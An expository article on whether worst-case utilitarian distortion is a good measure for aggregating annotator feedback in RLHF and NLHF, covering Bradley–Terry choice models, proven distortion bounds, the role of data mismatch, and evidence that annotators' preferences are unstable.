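# Is worst-case utilitarian distortion the right yardstick for aggregating annotator feedback?

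## What is distortion, and why is it applied to annotator feedback?

Distortion measures how much welfare a group can lose when a decision depends on which options people choose and ignores how much the choice matters to each of them. The idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Theorists first used it to compare voting rules. Since 2024, a growing number of researchers have applied it to language models, because developers train these models on the choices of many people who often disagree.

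Annotators compare a model's outputs, and their choices guide its further training. The standard method for using those choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading AI labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). When two annotators disagree about the same pair of outputs, RLHF has to resolve the disagreement without an explicit step for doing so, and distortion is one way to evaluate the result.

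### From comparisons to a trained model

The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Sometimes annotators rank a longer list and developers break the ranking up into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Numerical ratings would carry more information, but most people find it hard to put a number on how good an option is for them and fairly easy to say which of two they prefer. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues gave this as a reason for working with rankings in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012). Each comparison is therefore recorded as a prompt, a winner and a loser, with nothing about how much better the annotator thought the winner was. The usual training procedure pools everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them.

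Turning choices into numbers requires a model of how people choose. RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a response y has some utility u(y) for a given person, a number for how good it is for them. Then the chance that this person picks y over another response z is

$$\Pr(y \succ z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(y)-u(z))}}$$

The parameter β, or choice sharpness, measures how reliably the person picks the response with the higher utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β = 5, someone for whom the two responses differ by 0.1 picks the better one about 62 percent of the time, and someone for whom they differ by 1 picks it more than 99 percent of the time. As β grows, even tiny differences produce near-certain choices. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) describe an equivalent model in which the person perceives each utility with random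 error (from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β) and picks whichever response looks better at that moment.

RLHF applies this model once, to everybody. It looks for a single function r, the reward, that gives each response a score, and it adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as likely as possible, as if one person with utilities r had made them all. Formally, it minimises

$$\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

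where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. (β drops out because the scale of r absorbs it.) In practice r is a neural network, so it can also score responses that no annotator has ever seen.

The last stage trains the language model to earn a high reward. For this purpose a model is a policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Training starts from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training, and maximises

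$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times e^{r(y)/λ}, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When λ is small, a slight difference in reward shifts a lot of probability. Halpern and colleagues point out that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward can therefore be large in the finished model.

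### Fitting one reward is a form of voting

If all annotators had the same utilities and differed only through chance errors, the fitted reward r would, with enough data, match those utilities up to a constant and a scale factor. But annotators want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes r as the utility of a "mythical user", the single person who would best explain the pooled choices and who need not resemble any actual annotator.

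Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards, which represent this mythical user's preferences, rank responses in exactly the same order as the Borda rule. This voting rule ranks responses by how often they win against a randomly drawn rival.

The proof is short. Imagine raising the score of one response y very slightly. The fitted model predicts some average win rate for y against random rivals, and the data contain an actual one. If the prediction is too low, raising the score improves the fit; if it is too high, raising the score makes the fit worse. At the best fit, then, the two win rates must agree for every response:

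$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

The right-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response y. So one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues, who give the argument in this form, trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

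The theorem holds exactly only in an idealised setting where each response has its own freely adjustable score and comparisons are unlimited, so that the observed win rates equal those of the whole population. A response that never loses would earn an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. The rivals must come from a fixed pool, and the ranking depends on that pool, so adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others.

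Real reward models meet the first two conditions only roughly. A neural network computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it cannot change one score without affecting the others. Halpern and colleagues describe constructions in which a linear reward ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. They also report that many deployments replace a split vote on a pair with the majority's label before fitting the model, which changes the rule from Borda to Copeland. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The Borda theorem is best read as a description of the aggregation at the core of RLHF, from which real systems deviate.

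The Borda rule can pass over a Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both red and green by three votes to two. But Borda counts how often people rank each colour above another, and it picks red, which has a total of seven to blue's six and green's two.

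A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A maximal lottery avoids this problem by choosing a response at random, from a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to model training. It trains towards a policy that no rival beats in pairwise comparison, counting only rivals close enough to the reference policy, and it does not fit a reward.

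### A majority with little at stake

All of these rules use win rates, which can be misleading. Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 annotators | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 40 annotators | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

If nobody makes an error, B wins by 60 votes to 40. With only two responses, the Borda rule, the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery all select the majority's choice, which is B. But A's average welfare, meaning its mean utility over the whole population, is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, while B's is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. B therefore has less than half the welfare of A, and the loss ratio is 0.64 / 0.30, or about 2.13.

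RLHF approaches the same result as λ shrinks. A 60–40 split gives a reward gap of log(60/40), about 0.41, in favour of B. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the trained model produces B 60 percent of the time when λ is 1 and 98 percent of the time when λ is 0.1.

No other way of interpreting these votes would have reliably avoided the mistake. In a second population, 60 annotators give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1, while 40 give A 0.5 and B 0.4. The vote is again 60 to 40 for B, but this time B is clearly the better response, with an average utility of 0.76 against 0.20. A rule that uses only the votes must treat both populations alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no deterministic procedure that learns from comparisons, however many it gets, recovers the ranking by average utility in every population. The random errors in the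 Bradley–Terry model do not remove the problem, as Halpern and colleagues explain, because the probability of a choice is not proportional to the difference in utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the stakes with an imaginary chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves the majority a little reading time, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

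The same paper also proves that the Borda order and the average-utility order agree when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, under a mild condition on that distribution. The 60/40 population is far from meeting these conditions, since the same 40 people are far above the average on A and far below it on B.

### How the definition works, and where it came from

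Since comparisons cannot settle which response is best on average, one can ask instead how large the loss could be. Write W(π) for the average welfare of a policy π. Let f be an aggregation rule, that is, any procedure that turns many people's comparisons into one ranking, reward or policy, and let π_f be the policy that results from it. The distortion of f is

$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\max_{\pi}W(\pi)}{W(\pi_f)}$$

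The numerator is the best average welfare achievable with full knowledge of the utilities. The denominator is the average welfare the rule achieves, and "sup" takes the worst case over every population the model allows. A distortion of 1 is perfect. As Alipour and Goyal put it, a rule with distortion α guarantees at least a fraction 1/α of the best achievable welfare, whatever the utilities are.

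The 2.13 is therefore the loss on one instance, and only a lower bound on the distortion of majority voting. The worst case depends on which utilities the analyst allows. If the 60 annotators give A 0 and B 0.01, and the other 40 stay as they were, the votes do not change but the ratio rises to about 67. Replacing 0.01 with smaller positive numbers raises it without limit. Theorists usually prevent this by requiring each person's utilities to add up to one. Under that restriction, the ratio for a 60–40 vote between two responses is at most 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, which is not far above the 2.13 in the original example. The ratio approaches this limit when the 60 are almost indifferent and the 40 care only about A.

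Procaccia and Rosenschein defined distortion in 2006. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the following 15 years of work and opens with an even simpler case. Half of the voters slightly prefer the first of two options, with a utility of about 1/2 for each. The other half have a utility of 0 for the first option and 1 for the second. The vote is tied, so the rule has no basis for choosing between them, but the first option gives only about a third of the total utility of the second. Much of the later work computed this worst-case ratio for different voting rules. In the classical setting, where people rank without error, the bounds grow with the number of options. Other research studies metric distortion, in which each person's cost for an option is a distance in a common space.

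Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, proposed applying distortion to annotator feedback but warned that it would need adapting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, the theory often assumes that every voter ranks all of them, and the aim is to pick a winner. In RLHF, the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a handful of pairs, the annotators may not represent the wider population, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Taking the worst case over all utilities that fit the ballots makes sense when the ballots are complete and free of error. For sparse and noisy comparisons, Dai and Fleisig suggested using expected welfare and assuming some link between the preferences people report and the utilities that matter to them.

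A year later, Gölz and colleagues gave what they believe is the first systematic definition of distortion for alignment methods. In their model, each annotator has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. The number of comparisons goes to infinity, so the ratio excludes sampling error and measures only the loss that arises because comparisons are a poor guide to preference intensity. They changed the classical set-up in two ways.

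One change is that people now make errors, and these errors carry information about how strongly they prefer one option. In the 60/40 population with β = 5, the 60 annotators, who barely care, pick B only about 62 percent of the time, while the 40 pick A almost every time. A therefore wins roughly 62 percent of all comparisons, and the majority gets it right. B regains the majority only once β passes about 16, when even a difference of 0.1 produces fairly consistent choices. This is why the bounds in this literature depend on β, and why aggregation is, oddly, harder when people choose very reliably.

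The other change is to the numerator. A trained model may move only a limited distance from the reference policy, so Gölz and colleagues compare it with the best policy within the same distance. This avoids unfairly penalizing an aggregation rule for missing welfare that no permitted policy could reach. They treat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular variant that skips the separate reward model, as equivalent to RLHF.

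By this measure, NLHF has the best possible worst-case guarantee from one comparison per annotator, and RLHF does worse. However, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced RLHF's most extreme losses to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference policy produces. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the definition in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, seeking a bound within each of several overlapping groups of users as well as for the whole population. They also point out that the usual benchmark is limited to a single policy for everyone. If half of the users want only one response and half want only the other, the best single policy gives an average welfare of 1/2, while a policy that can distinguish the two kinds of user gives 1.

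### What the yardstick assumes

Boutilier and colleagues were open about the commitments behind this approach. They named three (that numerical utilities exist, that one can compare them between people, and that their sum is the goal) and added that none of the three is valid in every setting. Applied to annotator feedback, the full list is longer:

- Each annotator has a numerical utility for every response, and chooses according to it apart from random error.
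- That random error follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for all annotators.
- Utilities are comparable across people, so that 0.5 for one annotator counts for as much as 0.5 for another.
- The average is what matters, which means that a large gain for a few people can outweigh small losses for many.
- The annotators are a fair sample of the population whose welfare is at issue, and everyone in it receives the same policy.
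- The best measure of a rule is its ratio in the worst population that the model allows, however rare such a population may be.
- In metric distortion only, each person's cost for a response behaves like a distance in a space that all people and responses share.

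## What has distortion analysis concluded about current training methods?

The first results were bad for RLHF. In 2025, Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's worst-case loss of welfare can grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's grows only in proportion to β. A year later, Oko and colleagues showed that with suitable data RLHF does about as well as any method can. Both papers measure worst-case distortion, so their conclusions differ because of details in the proofs.

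### The setting

Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, with a finite list of possible responses. To collect a comparison, the developer samples two responses independently from the data distribution μ and shows them to a random member of the population. As before, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone is assumed to have the same β, which is debatable. The comparisons are anonymous, and in the basic version each annotator supplies only one, so the developer cannot group like-minded annotators and fit a separate reward to each group.

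The worst case covers all populations, reference policies and limits on the KL divergence from the reference policy. Developers usually penalise divergence instead of capping it, but the results still apply, because a policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a cap equal to its own divergence.

If each method's benchmark were the best policy that moves no further from the reference policy than the method's own, a method could ignore the annotators and still achieve a perfect distortion of 1. It could return the reference policy unchanged, which would then be compared only with itself.

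### How errors reveal intensity

The two 60/40 populations described earlier produce identical comparison results when annotators make no errors, but different results when they do. At β = 5, A wins about 62 percent of all comparisons in the first population, where the minority cares most. In the second, where the majority cares a great deal and the minority hardly at all, A wins only about 25 percent. In both cases, the response with the higher average welfare now wins most comparisons.

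This works because people who are almost indifferent choose almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out. If the probability of choosing A rose linearly with the difference in utility, the cancellation would be exact and A's win rate would depend only on the gap in average welfare between A and B. With enough comparisons, a developer could then always find the best response. Gölz and colleagues took this idea from a simpler voting model, in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility, so vote totals estimate total utility.

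The Bradley–Terry curve, however, is nearly straight only around the middle. At β = 5, a utility difference of 0.1 shifts the probability of a choice by 12 percentage points from an even split. A difference of 1, ten times as large, shifts it by only 49 points, about four times as much. Strong preferences therefore count too little relative to weak ones, and a large group with weak preferences can still outvote a small group with strong ones.

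### How much the bend can hide

A short lemma limits the damage. Write σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^{-t}), and consider one annotator's choice between x and y.

- If the annotator prefers x, the curve lies below its tangent at the midpoint, which has slope β/4. The probability of choosing x therefore exceeds 1/2 by at most β/4 times the utility difference.
- If the annotator prefers y, the curve lies below the straight line from its midpoint to its lowest value, which has slope σ(β) − 1/2. The probability of choosing x therefore falls short of 1/2 by at least σ(β) − 1/2 times the utility difference.

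The first slope is the steeper one, and utilities are never negative, so a single inequality covers both cases:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x)-\left(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right)u(y)$$

Averaging over the population turns the left side into x's win rate against y, written p(x ≻ y), and the utilities on the right into average welfare:

$$p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W(x)-\left(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right)W(y)$$

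Now suppose that x wins at least half of its comparisons with y. The left side is then zero or more, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{W(y)}{W(x)}\ \le\ \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}\ =\ \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The right-hand side, denoted κ, is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its average slope, so it measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. It is close to 1 for small β and close to β/2 for large β. At β = 5 it is 2.53, so a response that wins half its comparisons with a rival has at least 39 percent of the rival's average welfare.

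### A loss that no rule can avoid

Gölz and colleagues also constructed a population in which every aggregation rule loses a factor of about κ. A version with β = 5 has many responses. About 20 percent of annotators assign a utility of 1 to one response, *a*, and 0 to all the others. The remaining 80 percent assign 0 to *a* and 0.1 to each of the others.

Response a beats any other response 99 percent of the time in the first group and 38 percent of the time in the second. The group sizes, 19.9 percent and 80.1 percent, are chosen so that these rates average to exactly 50 percent. Comparisons between two of the other responses also split evenly, because nobody prefers either one. The data therefore look like fair coin flips, even though a has an average welfare of 0.20 and every other response has 0.08.

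More data would not help, because the comparisons would look the same if a different response were the special one. With m responses, any rule must choose at least one of them with a probability of 1/m or less, and if that one is special, the rule almost always chooses something else. The ratio in this example is about 2.48. It approaches κ as the 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the group sizes change to keep every pair even.

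The absolute loss shrinks along with it. If the 0.1 becomes 0.01, the best response has an average welfare of 0.025 and the others about 0.010. So the worst ratios come from populations where almost nobody gains much from any response. Alipour and Goyal make a related criticism of the framework. They call the criterion unstable because annotators in this model react to differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio.

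Knowing β exactly would not be enough for the developer to identify the best response. Halpern and colleagues point out that win rates can fail to determine which response is best even when there are only two.

However, the coin flips in the example look fair only because each annotator answers once. If the same person compares a with two different rivals and the errors in the two answers are independent, a wins both about 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for fair coins, because the people who value a choose it consistently. A rule that used such patterns could identify a.

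For this reason, when annotators supply two or more comparisons each, Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound only for rules that seldom choose a Condorcet loser, a response that loses the majority vote against every other response. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries are two such rules. In the example, a small change to the utilities turns a into a Condorcet loser even though it still has the highest average welfare, so these rules seldom choose it when they should.

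Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the full mix of preference types in a population. Part of the "unavoidable" loss therefore comes from pooling comparisons without recording who made them, a practice developers could change.

### Why NLHF reaches the limit

No rule can guarantee distortion below κ from one comparison per annotator, and NLHF guarantees κ. The proof treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy within the permitted distance of the reference policy. Each policy produces a response, a random annotator compares the two, and the player with the preferred response wins. Since the game is the same for both players, each has a strategy that wins at least half the time, whatever the other does. NLHF trains towards that strategy.

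One of the permitted rivals is π*, the policy with the highest average welfare. Nobody knows which policy this is, but the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted rival, so it does so against π* too. The lemma then applies, with the NLHF policy in the role of x and π* in the role of y:

$$0\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})-\left(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right)W(\pi^*)$$

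It follows that π* has at most κ times the average welfare of the NLHF policy.

The argument works for any reference policy, any distance limit and any data distribution that covers every pair. The distance need not be KL divergence, as long as any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. The number of responses does not matter either, whereas without errors even the best randomised rule loses a factor that grows with the square root of that number. The main idealisation is that the method has access to the win rate of every pair. In the theory, unlimited data supply these rates, but a real system has to estimate most of them with a neural network.

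To put a number on the bound, Gölz and colleagues suppose that an annotator who compares the best possible response with the worst picks the worst 1 percent of the time. Then β is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.60, and κ is about 2.34. NLHF would therefore deliver at least 43 percent of the best achievable average welfare, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The result depends on the assumed error rate, since κ is 1.64 at 5 percent and 3.46 at 0.1 percent.

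### RLHF without a distance limit

With no limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. This response can lose head to head to the best response, so the argument used for NLHF does not apply. Gölz and colleagues instead applied the lemma twice, once to compare the Borda winner with the average rival and once to relate that comparison to the best response. This gave a distortion bound of κ², which is of order β².

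Alipour and Goyal have since improved the bound to 2κ, or roughly β. If the Borda winner w beats the best response b\* head to head, the ratio is at most κ, as before. If it loses, it must make up the ground against the remaining responses, whose average welfare can be called R. Two inequalities then hold:

$$\kappa\,W(w)\ \ge\ R\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa\,W(w)\ \ge\ W(b^*)-R$$

The first inequality holds because w wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons with the remaining responses. The second holds because w does at least as well against them as b\* does. Adding the two gives 2κW(w) ≥ W(b\*).

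There is little room for further improvement, since Gölz and colleagues had already found populations in which the Borda rule loses a factor close to β when β is large. In these populations, nearly every comparison involves the same response, b. Response a ties with b and response c narrowly beats it, so c wins the Borda count even though its average welfare is only slightly more than 1/β of a's.

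The formulas in the two papers give these values:

| β | How often an annotator picks the worst possible response over the best | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF with no distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.00 |

(In the first row the upper figure is κ², which is the tighter bound when β is below about 3.8.)

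In this setting, then, RLHF's worst case is at most twice as bad as NLHF's. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of 2κ for the Copeland rule, which results from fitting rewards to majority labels. They also show that part of NLHF's advantage comes from randomization. Any deterministic rule that relies on win margins rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large, compared with about β/2 for NLHF.

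### How a distance limit can make the loss exponential

Under the distance limit, an RLHF policy may be unable to reach the response with the highest reward. It then has to choose among lower-reward responses, which the reward may rank badly. Gölz and colleagues built an example with three responses, whose utilities for β = 10 are as follows.

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
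| 99.95% of annotators | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

The reference policy produces a and b about half the time each and almost never produces c. The distance limit allows the policy to shift all its probability to either a or b, but not to give c a noticeable share. The choice is therefore between a and b, and a has about 220 times the average welfare of b. Asking annotators to compare the two directly would identify a as the better option, since a wins 73 percent of those comparisons.

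But hardly anyone does ask them, because nearly every comparison in the data involves c. The rewards of a and b therefore depend on how each performs against c, and both almost always lose. Out of 10,000 comparisons with c, b wins about 5.0 and a wins about 3.5:

- The tiny minority accounts for about 4.5 of b's wins, because its members love b. It accounts for only 2.3 of a's, because they are indifferent between a and c and choose at random.
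- The majority adds about 0.5 wins for b and 1.2 for a. Its members do prefer a to b, but both are so far below c that the preference barely affects their choices.

So b gets a higher reward than a if c appears at least 3,100 times as often in the data as either of them. No single scale of rewards can match all three win rates, and the fit is inaccurate on a versus b, which is the rarest comparison in the data but the only one that matters here. RLHF then moves nearly all its probability to b and delivers about 1/220 of the achievable welfare. NLHF, which uses the direct win rate of a over b, always delivers at least a fifth of it at this β. The factor by which RLHF falls short in this example grows roughly as e^β/(10β), so at β = 15 it is above 20,000.

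### The reply: a mismatch between data and model

The example depends entirely on c, which dominates the data even though the reference policy almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues pointed this out themselves. They left open how RLHF performs when the data distribution and the reference policy are the same, where they had only the lower bound of about β.

Oko and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab from the first paper, analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. They measure the mismatch with B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. They prove upper and lower bounds on distortion for several strengths of the KL penalty. In a representative regime, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch it is of order β, which is the best possible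 up to a constant factor.

Because B is a logarithm, even a large mismatch costs fairly little. If the two probabilities never differ by more than a factor of 1,000, B is about 6.9. An exponential loss requires something far more extreme. In their proof, Gölz and colleagues give c a reference probability below

$$e^{-2e^{\beta}}$$

which at β = 10 makes B larger than 44,000. Since B is then itself exponential in β, a distortion of order βB can be exponential too, and the two papers do not contradict each other. Oko and colleagues conclude that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

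The data match the reference policy when annotators compare fresh samples from the model that training starts from. They may not match when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's outputs or adds responses that the starting model would rarely write.

### The pairing of responses also matters

Gölz and colleagues prove that even with matching distributions, the distortion of ordinary RLHF can be arbitrarily large, whatever the value of β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Their proof uses a chain of responses in which each one beats the one before it but is slightly worse on average.

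At β = 5, the chain begins with a response that gives every annotator a utility of 1/3. The next response gives one third of them 0 and the rest 0.488. Average welfare falls from 0.333 to 0.325, but the new response wins 51 percent of its comparisons with the old one, because two mild gains count for more than one large loss. Each later response beats the one before it in the same way. The group that is currently best off drops to 0, and the other two groups together gain slightly less than it lost. Average welfare approaches zero as the chain grows.

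If annotators almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step, and RLHF chooses the last and worst response. The mismatch that B measures is small here, since the reference policy is uniform and all responses except the two at the ends appear equally often in the data, so the failure comes from the pairing alone. NLHF keeps its guarantee because it also uses the win rates of distant pairs, but it needs enough data to estimate those rates, even when such pairs are rare.

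A developer who compared each new version of a model only with the previous one would collect roughly this kind of data. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

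### Why the verdict changed

The two papers together show that no method that learns from one anonymous comparison per annotator can avoid a worst-case loss of order β. NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee however the developer collects the data. RLHF comes within a constant factor of that guarantee if the developer clips the rewards and draws pairs independently from the reference policy. Its guarantee weakens as the data diverge from that policy.

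The second paper's title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which would have been hard to defend from the first paper's results. Both papers define distortion the same way, and the only change to RLHF is clipping. They differ mainly in which situations count towards the worst case. Gölz and colleagues allowed any combination of data distribution and reference policy, including pairs that barely overlap, while Oko and colleagues limited how far apart the two could be. A distortion figure for a training method therefore means little unless analysts state which data they allowed.

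The choice of data can matter more to a developer than the choice of method. Switching from RLHF to NLHF improves the worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor when the comparison pairs are freshly and independently sampled from the reference policy, but the improvement could be much larger when the comparisons are old or come from another source.

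## Do annotators' choices reveal their welfare at all?

All the bounds so far assume that an annotator who picks a response is reporting, with some random error, which response is better for them. This assumption fails if annotators are answering a different question, such as which response is more accurate, or if they have no settled preference to report.

### What annotators are asked to judge

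Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority.

Extension suits some matters of taste, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral. Coyne thinks a company may properly decide this for itself. The annotator's job is then to guess which tone the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule a wrong guess. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. In this case, the reward should track the designers' utility rather than the annotators' enjoyment. Fitting one reward to all annotators also makes sense, because the "mythical user" behind it is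 now a real person or team. But the same cutoff would bias an estimate of average welfare, since it removes people whose tastes differ from the designers'.

When the prompt is a factual question, such as the safe dose of a medicine, annotators give evidence about which response is correct. Their votes should be weighted by expertise rather than by how much they care. If each of 101 annotators has a 70 percent chance of recognising the right answer, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Average annotator utility is the wrong target because the annotators may never take the medicine. It is defensible here to replace a split vote with the majority's label, even though this discards information about how much annotators care.

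Annotators can also supply evidence about what a population prefers, and distortion fits this case best. For example, if a developer wants to please its users and asks a representative sample which tone they like, average utility is a natural target.

Harm judgments can fall under any of the roles, but some call for the authority role. For example, reasonable people disagree about whether a model should say which objects academic studies most often document in cases of self-harm. A representative panel could settle this as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Its members would vote on what the model may do for everyone, including people unlike themselves, so their votes need not track their own benefit. They might choose to maximise average welfare, or they might choose another standard. Coyne treats the choice of aggregation rule as a question of fairness and legitimacy, with majority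 rule as a starting point.

Instructions rarely tell annotators whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves this open. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, and recommends collecting different kinds of judgment separately. Pooling them mixes answers to different questions, so the average has no clear meaning as a measure of welfare.

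### How stable the answers are

Annotators may not give stable answers even to a clear question. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar items more than once. In PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

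The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. These shares describe only cases selected for being inconsistent. PRISM participants also rated replies within conversations, so the same words may have deserved different scores at different points in a conversation.

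The other dataset Ghafouri and colleagues use comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that, in their view, made the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

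| Request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The last two rows look equally unstable for individuals, but they have different consequences for aggregation. In the software pair, people's changes nearly cancel out, so a large sample would give about the same average for either wording. In the reactor pair, the average drops by 15 points, and more raters would not remove the gap. (Some of it may be a real difference of opinion. One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and only the first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms.)

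Random inconsistency is a minor problem for distortion analysis, which already assumes that people make errors. If a fifth of all answers are coin flips, a 60–40 split becomes 58–42, and every other margin shrinks by the same factor. With enough data, the Borda ranking and the NLHF policy stay the same. The Bradley–Terry model can also represent a person with no opinion about two greetings, as someone with equal utilities for both. Errors are a bigger problem when they favour one kind of response, or when some groups make more errors than others and their preferences therefore count for less.

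There is some evidence that annotators' consistency is related to how harmful they rate prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a harm theme with how much they varied within random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five that decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

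If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed about 11 percent of the majority labels. Ghafouri and colleagues' headline figure is 18.6 percent, but that is close to the sum of the two counts (28 of 150), so 11 percent looks like the safer estimate.

Even that figure should be interpreted cautiously. The measure of inconsistency is the spread of ratings within a theme, so a person who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones can look inconsistent. Li and colleagues also chose many borderline prompts, where a label flips easily. Their participants judged how harmful a prompt was, not how much an answer would benefit them. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that consistent annotators have more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

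People also seem weakly committed to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to each choose between two responses in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps. Because the swap came after the choice, this does not prove that the original choice was arbitrary.

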